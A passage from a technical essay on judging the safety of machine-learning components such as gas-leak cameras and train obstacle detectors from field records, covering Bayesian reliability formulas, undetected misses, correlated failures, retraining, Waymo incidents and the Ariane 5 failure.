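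The best-known application is to self-driving cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a study by the RAND Corporation. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show at 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than theirs.

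They then suppose that the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than that. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the developers succeeded, 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

A single fatality greatly increases the mileage needed to support a safety claim. The 2020 paper considers a stricter claim of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, again with 90% prior confidence. Its formula requires about 186 million miles if there are no fatalities and 3.88 billion, more than 20 times as many, if there is one. After one fatality, an analyst who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would need only 1.15 billion miles.

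The jump follows from taking the worst case seriously, though it seems odd given the assessor's initial confidence. A car that is "at least 100 times safer" might almost never kill anyone, and the analysis allows for a rate as low as one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles. If safe cars kill that rarely, a fatality is strong evidence that the car isn't one of them. This matters to makers of learned components because their products do fail occasionally. If they make a bold prior claim, the first missed leak could seriously weaken their safety case.

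### Where could 90% confidence in a network come from?

Zhao and colleagues draw their confidence mostly from parts of the car other than the neural network. Their cars have safety subsystems with simple jobs, such as stopping the vehicle, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods. The confidence comes from the share of similar subsystems, verified in a similar way, that turned out after long use to have no safety faults. They also mention simulation and formal verification of neural networks (mathematical proof that a network has some stated property) as sources of confidence.

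The hypothetical camera and train have no such subsystem, so their makers would need confidence in the network itself. Formal verification helps only if engineers can give a mathematical definition of the property they want to prove. They can do that for "the output doesn't change when the picture gets slightly brighter", but not for "the camera recognises a leak".

Controlled gas releases test the camera more directly, but the zero-failure formula applies to them just as it does to service. The maker would need about 2,300 releases without a miss to be 90% confident that the camera misses no more than one leak in 1,000. If those releases were realistic enough to count as evidence, the first 299 would already have supported the SIL 2 claim without the prior.

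The remaining evidence is the maker's past products. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier networks, built in the same way for a similar job, that all met the goal of one miss in 1,000 leaks. Showing at 95% confidence that just one of them met it would require detecting 3,000 leaks without a miss, which would take a fleet of 2,000 cameras 15 years.

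## Can the field record show that a learned component failed?

A record of 3,000 leaks without a miss is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed a miss. When the gas camera misses a leak, the network outputs "no gas", which is the correct output almost all the rest of the time. The camera logs no error code, and its self-tests pass because no part of it has broken. If the plant has no other way of finding leaks, the camera's record will always look perfect, because a leak that nobody knows about is counted neither as a demand nor as a failure.

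Many misses also do no visible harm. A small cloud of gas may disperse before it reaches a flame, and a person on the railway may step clear in time. Other protection can also hide a miss. If a worker smells the gas and presses the shutdown button, or a driver brakes for a person the detector missed, the incident report describes a safe outcome and may not mention the learned component.

Unnoticed misses weaken a clean record by a predictable amount. If people notice only a share d of dangerous failures, the failure-free hours needed for confidence C in a limit λ become

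T = −ln(1 − C) / (λd)

and the number of failure-free demands grows in the same proportion. Suppose the railway notices one miss in ten. Showing that its 500 trains miss no more than 1% of obstacles then takes about 3,000 obstacles instead of 300, or seven months instead of three weeks. A SIL 3 claim takes 100 years instead of 10. The railway also has to estimate d, and a clean record can't help with that, because a good detector and a poor reporting system both produce an empty list of failures.

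*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) covers 36 publicly documented incidents involving many kinds of AI systems. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert fired, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The sample is small and isn't specific to safety functions. It also includes only failures that somebody eventually found, so the true share of failures that trigger no alert is probably higher.

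Driverless taxis show how much the number of recorded failures depends on who is looking for them. In autumn 2025, some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A record based on crashes would have shown no failures. School districts documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

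Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta on the same date. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged earlier incidents highly likely because the cars were covering about two million miles a week. Waymo traced the behaviour to a change in how its software predicted what other road users would do. This kind of failure is different from a missed detection, but it was just as hard to notice.

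### Finding out what was really there

Classifying an event requires knowing the ground truth, meaning what was in front of the component and what it should have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to establish it for a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. Engineers first set a rule for determining the correct answer without using the monitor's own score.

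If the monitor allows a movement and nothing else interferes, later events can show whether it was right. A train gets closer to whatever is on the line, so a clear picture taken at 50 metres can show what was in a blurred one taken at 500 metres. But an uneventful passage proves little, because a person may have left the track seconds before the train arrived. The rule for the trains should therefore depend on whether anyone was in the train's path when the detector produced its output, not on whether the train hit anyone.

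Human reviewers can use recordings to judge whether a component failed. Salako and Muhammad point to a large American trial of connected cars in 2012 and 2013, which recorded video and took vehicle data ten times a second. Analysts could use these records to distinguish valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system correctly gave no alert.

Reviewing a random sample of footage takes a lot of time when demands are rare. The 2,000 gas cameras run for 17.5 million hours a year, and about 200 leaks occur in their view, so a random 1% sample would contain about two leaks in 175,000 hours of footage. Reviewing only the footage that the network flagged would be faster but would reveal no misses.

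Reviewers also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, which cameras on the bus recorded. The assistant was working live. A reviewer with more time might do better, but their label would still be a judgement.

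A field record sometimes lacks the data needed to show that a learned component failed. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studied simulated two-armed robots that signalled success on tasks they had failed. Measurements of the robots' joints and movements were enough to detect nearly all the false successes when a robot had misplaced a cube, but the experimenters also needed camera images when it had failed to seat a peg in a socket. Similarly, an ordinary security camera doesn't show methane, so a plant's owner has to choose the extra sensors before recording begins.

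The plant could estimate the network's miss rate if it had an independent source of leak reports. If workers on their rounds find 100 leaks within view of the cameras, and the network had flagged 95 of them, the estimated miss rate is 5%. This assumes that the leaks workers find are about as hard for the network to detect as the rest. The estimate may be too low, because large leaks are easier for both workers and the network to detect.

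False alarms are also hard to identify, because an intervention changes what happens next. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers can use counterfactual replay to simulate what would have happened without the intervention. The same method can uncover misses that a driver hid by intervening. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) describes simulating the few seconds after a test driver takes over, as though the driver had not intervened, and looking for collisions and near misses.

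Whether an episode counts as a failure depends on the simulator. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that engineers have to model how other people would have reacted, and that the simulated car must brake as the real one does. Schwall and colleagues warn that later models may give different outcomes. A failure could therefore enter or leave the record years later without new evidence from the road. No one can check an episode's simulated outcome against what would really have happened, because real driving records only one outcome per episode, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out. That paper's benchmark runs in a simulator, which can repeat a scene with a different action.

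Trains need less of this modelling, since they can't steer. The railway can identify a false alarm without replay by checking whether there was an obstacle on the line when the detector sent the brake command, provided the recording starts early enough. The gas camera's alarms are harder to check, because a shutdown lowers the pressure in the pipe and the leak may stop before anyone arrives to look for it.

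### When the log doesn't separate misses from false alarms

Salako and Muhammad also calculate what an assessor loses when a log records failures but not their kind. On each classification, their classifier has unknown probabilities P of a false alarm and Q of a miss. The assessor wants confidence that the total error probability, P + Q, is below some limit. The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), so each result is a worst case.

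In the main example, the assessor starts out 90% sure that the total is no more than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and needs 95% confidence in a looser limit. The assessor also believes that no classifier is perfect, and assumes the error probability is at least 10⁻¹⁵. As long as the classifier makes no errors, the detail in the log does not affect the result.

Then the classifier makes one error, and confidence drops. The table shows roughly how many further error-free classifications would restore it to 95%. The last column follows the paper's example, and the middle column comes from applying the paper's formulas to a shorter record.

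| What the assessor knows | Error after 10 billion clean classifications | Error after 900 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Failure type not recorded | 60 billion | 9 billion |
| Type recorded, with a floor under P and another under Q | 160 billion | More than 10 trillion |
| Type recorded, with a floor under the total only | Never recovers | Never recovers |

If 500 trains each made ten classifications a second, they would make about 108 billion a year and take more than 90 years to reach 10 trillion.

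"Never" follows from the worst case. Suppose the error was a false alarm. If only the total has a floor, a good classifier's rare errors could all be misses. In that case, a good classifier could not have produced the false alarm, so this classifier must be a bad one, and no number of later successes can change that. If P has its own floor, a good classifier could have produced the false alarm, but the probability may be extremely small, so it takes an enormous error-free record to outweigh the false alarm.

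If the log records only "one failure", the calculation can't take these cases into account. After 900 billion classifications, the worst case is a comparison between a classifier exactly at the goal and one slightly worse, which are about equally likely to have made a single error. Confidence therefore recovers quickly, and the assessor with less information ends up more confident. Salako and Muhammad consider this dangerously optimistic. They propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. For two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

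The last row of the table probably matters least in practice. Few assessors would believe that an image recogniser might be incapable of false alarms, and ruling that out is enough to make recovery possible. The exact floors matter less than one might expect, since raising both a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹², still leaves nearly 6 trillion classifications in the second row. However, the gap between the first two rows depends heavily on the length of the record, and after 10 billion classifications it is less than a factor of three. Salako and Muhammad chose their targets for illustration and have not tied them to vehicle hazard rates. They also assume that every label in the log is correct.

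A simpler reason to record the type for a SIL claim is that only misses count as dangerous failures, and a single accuracy figure can be high even when the detector is useless. Each train makes about 216 million classifications a year and meets ten obstacles. If each obstacle stays in view for ten seconds, a detector that never reported any obstacle would still be 99.9995% accurate.

### Observations that are not independent

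Those 216 million classifications also amount to far fewer than 216 million independent trials, because a network that misses a fallen tree in one picture will probably miss it in the next, nearly identical picture. Salako and Muhammad count each use of the classifier as a trial, rather than each sensor sample, but accept that successive uses may still be linked. In their invented example log, six successive decisions include two correct interventions, a false alarm and a miss, while the gap to an object shrinks by less than four metres.

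The railway would do better to count each encounter with an obstacle as one demand, and to call it a success only if braking started early enough.

Even separate encounters can be linked, because all the trains have the same weights. If snow on a fallen branch causes one train's detector to fail, it will cause the others to fail on the same morning. Waymo had a comparable problem with floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. One storm could trigger that fault in every affected car in a city. NHTSA says Waymo tightened the weather limits for all affected vehicles while it worked on a permanent remedy.

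Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of linked demands. Let x be the probability of failure on any one demand, and λ the probability that a failure follows a failure (here λ is not a failure rate). The chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the demands are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts, with longer clean runs between them. With x at 1% and λ at 90%, a burst lasts ten demands on average, and a claim at 95% confidence needs about 3,000 clean demands, compared with 299 if demands are independent. If λ is 100%, every later outcome matches the first, so a component that fails on 1% of demands has a 99% chance of a clean record of any length.

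Assessors seldom know λ, so Salako and Zhao allow for doubt about it. In their example, an assessor wants to show that a protection system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. The assessor mostly believes that demands are independent, but gives a 5% chance that failures come in bursts and another 5% that failures and successes tend to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

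This happens because a good but imperfect component should fail eventually, so a very long clean record becomes unlikely even for a good one. With a bad component whose demands are perfectly linked, a clean record doesn't become less likely as it grows. The tests might all have been easy, for instance, or the method of judging the outputs might not register failures. A railway that doesn't notice misses has the second problem, and running the trains for longer won't solve it.

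Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the claim they support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example with 100,000 failure-free tests and a development goal of one failure in 100,000 demands. An assessor who is certain of independence can claim, with 99% confidence, a failure probability of no more than 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor instead gives bursts a prior probability of 0.35%, they can claim no better than one failure in ten demands, which is about 2,100 times weaker.

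Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the software might have no faults, since perfect software would also produce a clean record of any length. If an assessor starts out 70% sure that the software is perfect and gives bursts a 5% chance, their confidence levels off at about 93%. Assuming that perfection is possible may be reasonable for a very simple reactor protection system, but not for an image recogniser.

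A few recorded failures can help build confidence in a component. They show that the demands were not all easy and that someone was recording failures, which rules out perfectly linked demands as an explanation. The assessor's confidence can then grow towards certainty, but only after much more failure-free operation and only if their initial belief in the component was strong enough.

### The log a train operator would need

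Most of what Salako and Muhammad would record for a self-driving car also applies to a train. The railway would need to add information about linked encounters and how it found each miss.

| What to record | Why the assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and processor | To tie each encounter to one configuration |
| Synchronised sensor data, speed, position and brake commands, starting before the event | To judge the detector's answer later, or replay the event |
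| The detector's output at each decision | To see when it first reported the obstacle |
| Light, weather, place and speed | To see which conditions the record covers |
| What was on the line, and whether footage, a reviewer or a replay settled it | To give weaker labels less weight |
| Correct detection, correct "clear", false alarm or miss | To count dangerous failures separately |
| Action by a remote operator or another safety system | To find misses that something else hid |
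| A number for each encounter and each spell of weather | To group observations that are not independent |
| Periods when recording failed | To remove them from the operating history |

Some encounters will remain unresolved. The assessor should count them as misses, or show that the conclusion would survive if they were.

The recorder's triggers matter as much as the list of entries. If the train saves footage only when the detector raises an alarm, it will never save footage of a miss. The railway therefore needs triggers that don't depend on the detector, such as impact sensors, reports from track workers and other trains, and damage that depot staff find during inspections. It also needs a random sample of footage from periods when nothing seemed to happen, labelled by people who can't see the detector's output.

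Reviewing a 1% sample of the fleet's running would take 30,000 hours a year at normal playing speed, or about 15 full-time reviewers. The sample would contain about 50 obstacles. If the detector missed none of them, reviewers could conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate was below 6%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take six years of sampling without a miss. A second detector of a different kind, such as a radar, could pick out many more encounters for review, and it would not have to be connected to the brakes.

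## Does the operating history survive retraining or a software update?

An operating history that takes years to collect is most useful if the component stays the same for years, but makers of learned components often want to update them sooner. When a gas camera misses a leak in fog, the obvious remedy is to add pictures of foggy leaks to the training data and release new weights. The assessor then has to decide how much of the old version's history still counts.

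Schäbe and Braband would usually count none of the operating history from before a software change, because they regard a component as a different one once a bug has been fixed. They rely on the Poisson model, which requires failures to arise at a steady average rate. A change to the software can remove faults, add new ones, or make an existing fault easier to trigger. The old hours measure the failure rate before the change, and the model does not relate that rate to the rate afterwards.

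Adding up the hours of several versions doesn't get round this. If version 1 runs for T₁ hours with failure rate λ₁, version 2 runs for T₂ hours with rate λ₂, and so on, the probability that none of them fails is

e^(−(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + …))

The probability of seeing no failures across all versions depends only on their average failure rate, weighted by operating hours. A failure-free combined record therefore supports a claim about that average, and the version now in service may be much worse. IEC 61508 lets a supplier pool releases with a quantitative justification, which has to address this possibility.

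### Retraining is not like an ordinary repair

When programmers correct a faulty line of code, they can trace which inputs reach that line and which other parts of the program use its result. If the fault affected only readings below −20°C, the corrected program should behave as before at −20°C and above.

Retraining has no such boundary. The training program adjusts nearly all of the weights a little, each in the direction that would reduce errors on the training pictures. The network uses the same weights for every picture, so teaching it about fog can change its answer for a leak in bright sun. Developers can hold most of the weights fixed and retrain only the last few layers, but every picture still passes through those layers. Morikawa and Matsubara therefore want engineers to validate the whole system again after any retraining. They argue from the structure of networks and don't measure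 how much a typical retraining changes.

An updated network can miss fewer leaks overall and still miss some that the old one caught. Suppose the old network misses 10 leaks out of 1,000 in a test and the new one misses 8. The new network may catch 7 of those 10 but miss 5 that the old one caught. Engineers call these new misses regressions. If all five involve steam at one refinery, the fleet's miss rate improves while that refinery's gets worse, and an owner there who relied on prior use no longer has the performance that the old record showed.

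A software change caused Waymo's trouble with school buses in 2025, which shows that an update can introduce a problem into a system with a long record. Miles driven before the change provided no evidence of the problem.

### An update every six weeks

Suppose the railway sends new weights to its 500 trains every six weeks. The fleet runs for 3 million hours a year, so each version gets about 346,000 hours. If no dangerous failure occurs, those hours support a dangerous failure rate below 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence, which is just within the SIL 1 range. SIL 2 would require 3 million hours on one version, also without a dangerous failure.

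Even for the SIL 1 claim, each version spends most of its time in service without a sufficient record of its own. A version takes about five weeks to build up its 300,000 hours, and the railway replaces it a week later.

Prior confidence reduces the operating hours needed, but one version still doesn't accumulate enough. By the formula for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), an assessor who is already 90% sure that a version is ten times better than the SIL 2 limit needs about 830,000 failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence in that limit, which is 2.4 times what one version accumulates.

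The railway also cannot rely on the yearly total, because a year without failures supports only an average rate below the SIL 2 limit across nearly nine versions. If all but one of them were perfect, the remaining one could fail at almost nine times the limit and the fleet would have the same 5% chance of a year without failures.

The gas cameras do worse, because they encounter only about 23 leaks in six weeks and SIL 1 requires 29 detected without a miss. A maker who updates them every six weeks could never show even SIL 1 from one version's record.

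### The case for partial credit

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think one could reasonably call the rule in IEC 61508 "too Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but they consider this rare. The old record is still relevant evidence, though less so than before, and it is hard to say how much less.

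They and their colleagues have used CBI to work on that difficulty. The assessor states one extra belief, a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and CBI again gives the worst case.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest version. Its typical case is a reactor protection system whose replacement does the same job in the same plant. The assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The table shows how the worst-case expected probability that the new system fails on a demand changes as it handles more demands without failing.

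| Clean demands on the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

The 11.1% comes from assuming the worst case for each doubt. There is a 10% chance that the new system is worse, and the assessor has put no limit on how much worse, so CBI assumes that in this case it fails on every demand. CBI treats the 1% doubt about the old system in the same way. In the remaining 89% of cases, the new system fails once in 1,000 demands.

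Ten demands without a failure remove most of this, because a system that always fails would have failed on the first. But the figures never drop below 0.1%, however long the new system runs, because "no worse than the old system" allows the two to be equal, and the assessor has said only that the old one fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and colleagues get lower figures if the assessor also gives the old system some chance of never failing, but that assumption doesn't suit an image recogniser.

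The starting belief also takes a lot of evidence to support. To be 99% sure from the operating record alone that the old camera network misses no more than one leak in 1,000, the maker would need a record of about 4,600 leaks with none missed, or 23 years of the fleet's service.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using everything the assessor believes about the old system's failure probability as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be at least as good. The upgrade might have turned a very bad system into a moderately bad one, which is more likely to survive a test. In one of their examples, after the new system handles 10,000 demands without failure, its expected failure probability is 1.4 in 10,000 in the worst case, but reusing the old prior gives 0.8 in 10,000.

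### Counting the old version's record directly

In the calculation above, the old record affects the result only through the assessor's prior beliefs. Zhao and colleagues, working with self-driving cars, instead put both the old and new records into the formula. In their earlier example, an assessor with strong prior confidence needed 69 million fatality-free miles to accept a car as no more dangerous than human drivers. Suppose version A has driven those 69 million miles and the company then releases version B.

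If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, far more than A did. B can need more miles than A because the assessor started with a 90% belief that A met a very strict numerical goal, but for B has stated only a comparison with A, which is a weaker belief. This difference explains why the assessor could apparently do better by ignoring A.

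The same formula applied to the gas cameras shows how the credit works. Take an assessor who is 90% sure that the old network misses no more than one leak in 1,000, is 95% sure that the retrained one is no worse, and wants to claim SIL 2. Imagine 1,000 upgrades that fit these beliefs. The worst mixture contains:

- 850 in which both versions miss one leak in 1,000;
- 100 in which both miss slightly more than one in 100;
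- 50 in which the old version was perfect and the new one misses slightly more than one in 100.

After the old version has caught 200 leaks without a miss, about 696, 13 and 50 of these remain. That record rules out nearly all the networks that were bad from the start, but none of the 50 upgrades that went wrong, because the old version was good in those cases. Confidence in the new version is 696 out of 759, or 92%, and the new version must itself catch 61 leaks without a miss to raise that to 95%.

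The next table repeats the calculation for other records and degrees of confidence. Each entry is the number of clean leaks the new version needs.

| Old version's clean record | 99% sure the new one is no worse | 95% sure | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 leaks (5 months) | 24 | 91 | 218 |
| 200 leaks (1 year) | 0 | 61 | 217 |
| 600 leaks (3 years) | 0 | 80 | 254 |
| 2,000 leaks (10 years) | 51 | 234 | 409 |

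A new network judged without the old record needs 83 leaks if we start with a 90% belief that it meets the goal, and 299 by the ordinary formula, which assumes no prior belief. The old record therefore helps a lot at 99% and a little at 95%. At 80%, it saves some leaks compared with the ordinary formula until the record becomes very long.

The figures get worse towards the bottom because a very long clean record makes it more likely that the old version was perfect, and in the worst mixture every perfect old version has a bad successor. A network that misses one leak in 1,000 has only a 14% chance of catching 2,000 in a row, while a perfect one is certain to.

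Salako and colleagues ease this by letting the assessor also hold a belief about whether the new version meets its own goal. In their car example, with 90% confidence that each version meets its goal and 95% confidence that the new one is no worse, a car assessed by itself needs 75.5 million clean miles. By their formula, 75.5 million clean miles on the old version cut the new version's requirement to 51 million. The requirement is lowest, at about 17 million, when the old version has 460 million clean miles, and it rises to 112 million when the old version has 10 billion. Few makers will have a record long enough for that rise to matter. In practice, most of the benefit comes early, and a maker can't make up for doubts about an upgrade by adding more years of the previous version's record.

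### When the old record can't do harm

Favourable evidence about the old version can, oddly, count against the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, attribute this to what the assessor has claimed. "I am 95% sure that the new version is no worse" is an overall figure, so the assessor could be nearly certain of improvement if the old version was poor and very doubtful if it was excellent.

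They replace it with a stronger belief, "unconditional improvement", which holds that the new version is no worse with probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure probability was. Learning that the old version was excellent then leaves φ unchanged, and more clean operation of the old version always helps, though the benefit levels off. As the old record grows without limit, the lowest confidence in the new version approaches the figure that the CBI formula gives for a single component, with φ in place of the prior confidence in the goal. If the new version has not yet faced any demands, that figure is φ. An assessor who is 90% sure of the improvement can't exceed 90% on the old record alone, and needs the new camera network to handle 83 leaks without a failure to reach 95%.

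*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) considers the case where the assessor has some confidence that the software has no faults. According to Salako and Muhammad, earlier operation can then strengthen a claim when there is little data from after the change. This doesn't help support a claim about an image recogniser either.

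### Can anyone be 95% sure that retraining did no harm?

The mathematics is sound, but the argument depends entirely on the evidence for φ. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence, three of which are relevant here.

One kind of evidence is that the new system comes from a better development process. This supports a belief about the products of the two processes in general, but a particular replacement may still be unusually bad, or the old system unusually good. Another is that engineers have removed known defects, in which case φ depends on how often similar repairs have made things worse. The best evidence is that engineers have left the old system alone and added an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action, so the new arrangement can fail only on demands where the old one would have failed too.

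I think retraining a camera to catch foggy leaks belongs with the better development process, because a retrained network is a new product of the training program, not the old network with a part repaired. The maker will naturally describe the change as removing a defect, but the distinction also matters for the mathematics. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues use a replacement built by better methods as their example of a change that leads to the peak and decline, not to unconditional improvement.

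The history of past retrainings could supply a figure for φ. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for a method that has always succeeded, under which 18 successes out of 18 justify 95% confidence in the next one, and 98 out of 98 justify 99%. At one update every six weeks, 18 updates take about two years and 98 take about 11. The maker would also have to know that each update was no worse than the version it replaced, and the record of a single version is usually too short to show this.

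Replaying old recordings is more promising. If the maker kept the footage of every known leak, the retrained network can process it in an afternoon. A network that judges each picture separately will give the same answers in replay as it would have given on site, provided the rest of the camera is unchanged. If it catches all 299 of 299 recorded leaks, the ordinary formula supports SIL 2 without any credit for the old network's success in catching them. The recordings therefore remain useful after the update.

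The maker must keep those recordings out of the training data, but developers most want to train on recordings of real leaks, especially missed ones. The collection also contains only leaks that somebody noticed, so it may have too few of the ones that are hard for networks to detect. On the trains, a replay is valid only up to the point where the old detector braked.

These doubts can be organised using safety-argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote at the consultancy Adelard for autonomous systems that include machine learning. One template deals entirely with change. In it, developers argue that the agreed changes are adequate, that they have implemented and deployed them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. Developers using the templates also list "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might fail. If the claim is "the retrained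 network is no worse", a leak that only the old network caught would be evidence against it. If developers discovered that replayed leaks had been in the training set, the claim would lose its support but could still be true.

Doubt also accumulates over frequent updates. If an assessor gives each of nine updates a 99% chance of being harmless, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all nine were harmless is 91%. At 95% for each update, it is 63%. The versions in between add some evidence, but each ran for only six weeks.

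The added monitor suggests a way for a maker to have both a long record and regular retraining. The maker could keep the old frozen network in the camera and run the retrained one beside it, raising the alarm if either reports a leak. The pair can't miss a leak that the old network alone would have caught, unless the code that combines them is faulty or the extra work slows the processor too much. The maker could then replace the second network every six weeks and leave the first, with its record, untouched. This requires more computing and produces more false alarms, because either network can trigger one. On a train, false alarms cause unnecessary braking, which may make the arrangement unacceptable.

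### Trends across updates

Another approach is to use reliability-growth models, which measure how the software improves as it changes. They assume that engineers find and fix a fault after each failure, so the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. The model fits a curve to the gaps so far and predicts the next one. Schäbe and Braband mention these models as the alternative when software changes and a constant failure rate no longer applies.

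Zhao and colleagues applied growth models to Waymo's road tests in California. The data covered 51 months and 528 disengagements, which are occasions when control passed from the car to its test driver. Waymo reported only monthly totals, so they placed each month's disengagements at random within the month, and repeated this to check whether the placement affected the results. They used software that contains eight growth models to predict, after each disengagement, the median distance to the next one.

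The models gave different predictions, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic compared with what happened next. Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated the models by using the errors in each one's earlier predictions to correct its new ones. This brought the predictions much closer together, and by the end those from four of the five plotted models were roughly the same. Their best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

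They recommend the method for planning tests but not for judging safety. Judging safety requires a prediction made just after the latest update, which may have broken the trend. The model's predictions can't reflect such a break until the next failure. That wait is short for disengagements but may be long for fatal crashes. At two million miles a week, a fleet whose latest update had made it ten times as dangerous as human drivers would still go more than four weeks, on average, before the first death.

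In their 2020 paper they add that disengagements are a poor measure of danger. Test drivers take over when nothing is wrong, because the ride is uncomfortable or they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar situation. They also overlook dangerous moments that end well by luck. As the car improves, its driver may pay less attention and intervene less often, so the count can fall through inattention. A company that expects the public to judge it by disengagements also has an incentive to reduce them instead of the danger.

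Growth models might still contribute to φ or to the prior confidence in a goal, but someone would first have to show that a model's "99% confidence" statements are correct about 99% of the time. Engineers have rarely checked growth models at confidence levels that high. The argument would also need grounds for believing that every update is an improvement, and Zhao and colleagues doubt whether anyone can provide them for learned systems. They suggest starting with restrictions on training and libraries of regression tests.

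### Which changes make a different component?

Retraining is the clearest case, but a learned component can change while its weights stay the same. Salako and Muhammad limit their own results to the period between significant updates, and they count a new decision threshold as one, along with further training. The position for the gas camera would be roughly this:

| Change | Effect on detection | Does the record of caught leaks still count? |
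|---|---|---|
| New weights | Any picture may get a different answer | No, apart from the partial credit above |
| Lower alarm threshold | Everything that raised an alarm before still does | Yes, but the false-alarm record doesn't |
| Higher alarm threshold | Leaks with middling scores are now missed | Only for leaks that scored above the new threshold |
| New processor or compiler | Rounding differs slightly, and speed may differ | Yes, if a replay shows matching outputs and timing |
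| Weights stored with fewer digits | Every calculation changes a little | Treat as new weights |
| New preprocessing | The network receives different numbers for the same scene | No |
| Code that plays no part in detection | None, if engineers can show that it is separate | Yes |

The alarm threshold is an exception to the strict rule. The network scores each picture, and the camera raises an alarm if the score is high enough. Lowering the threshold can't make the camera miss a leak it would have caught before, so the argument for the added monitor applies here too. However, too many false alarms may lead operators to ignore the camera or switch it off.

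A change of processor or compiler is easy to overlook because it leaves the weights file, and so its checksum, unchanged. A new compiler may add up the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last few digits of the result. That can alter an answer only when the score is very close to the threshold. The maker can replay recorded leaks on the old and new builds, find the largest difference in score, and check how many leaks in the record cleared the threshold by less than that. If none did, there is little reason to discard the record. Morikawa and Matsubara's demand for an identical binary and an identical microprocessor is simpler to enforce, but a maker would lose the whole record whenever a chip went out of production.

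Preprocessing deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Before a picture reaches the network, ordinary code resizes it, adjusts the contrast and perhaps corrects for lens distortion. A programmer could improve the contrast step with a dozen well-reviewed lines of code. This would count as a small change in a conventional impact analysis, but it would alter every picture the network receives.

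## Does the history still count in a new place or under changed conditions?

A component can fail more often when its surroundings change, even if its code and weights stay the same. On Ariane 5's first flight, the navigation unit, reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4, stopped working 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, and the rocket broke up.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to a function that aligns the inertial reference unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown halted at the last moment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the function, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that had worked on Ariane 4.

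One variable in that function depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity and overflows if it exceeds a fixed limit. The programmers had found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed those were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true on Ariane 4, whose flight path could not bring the variable up to the limit in the first 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

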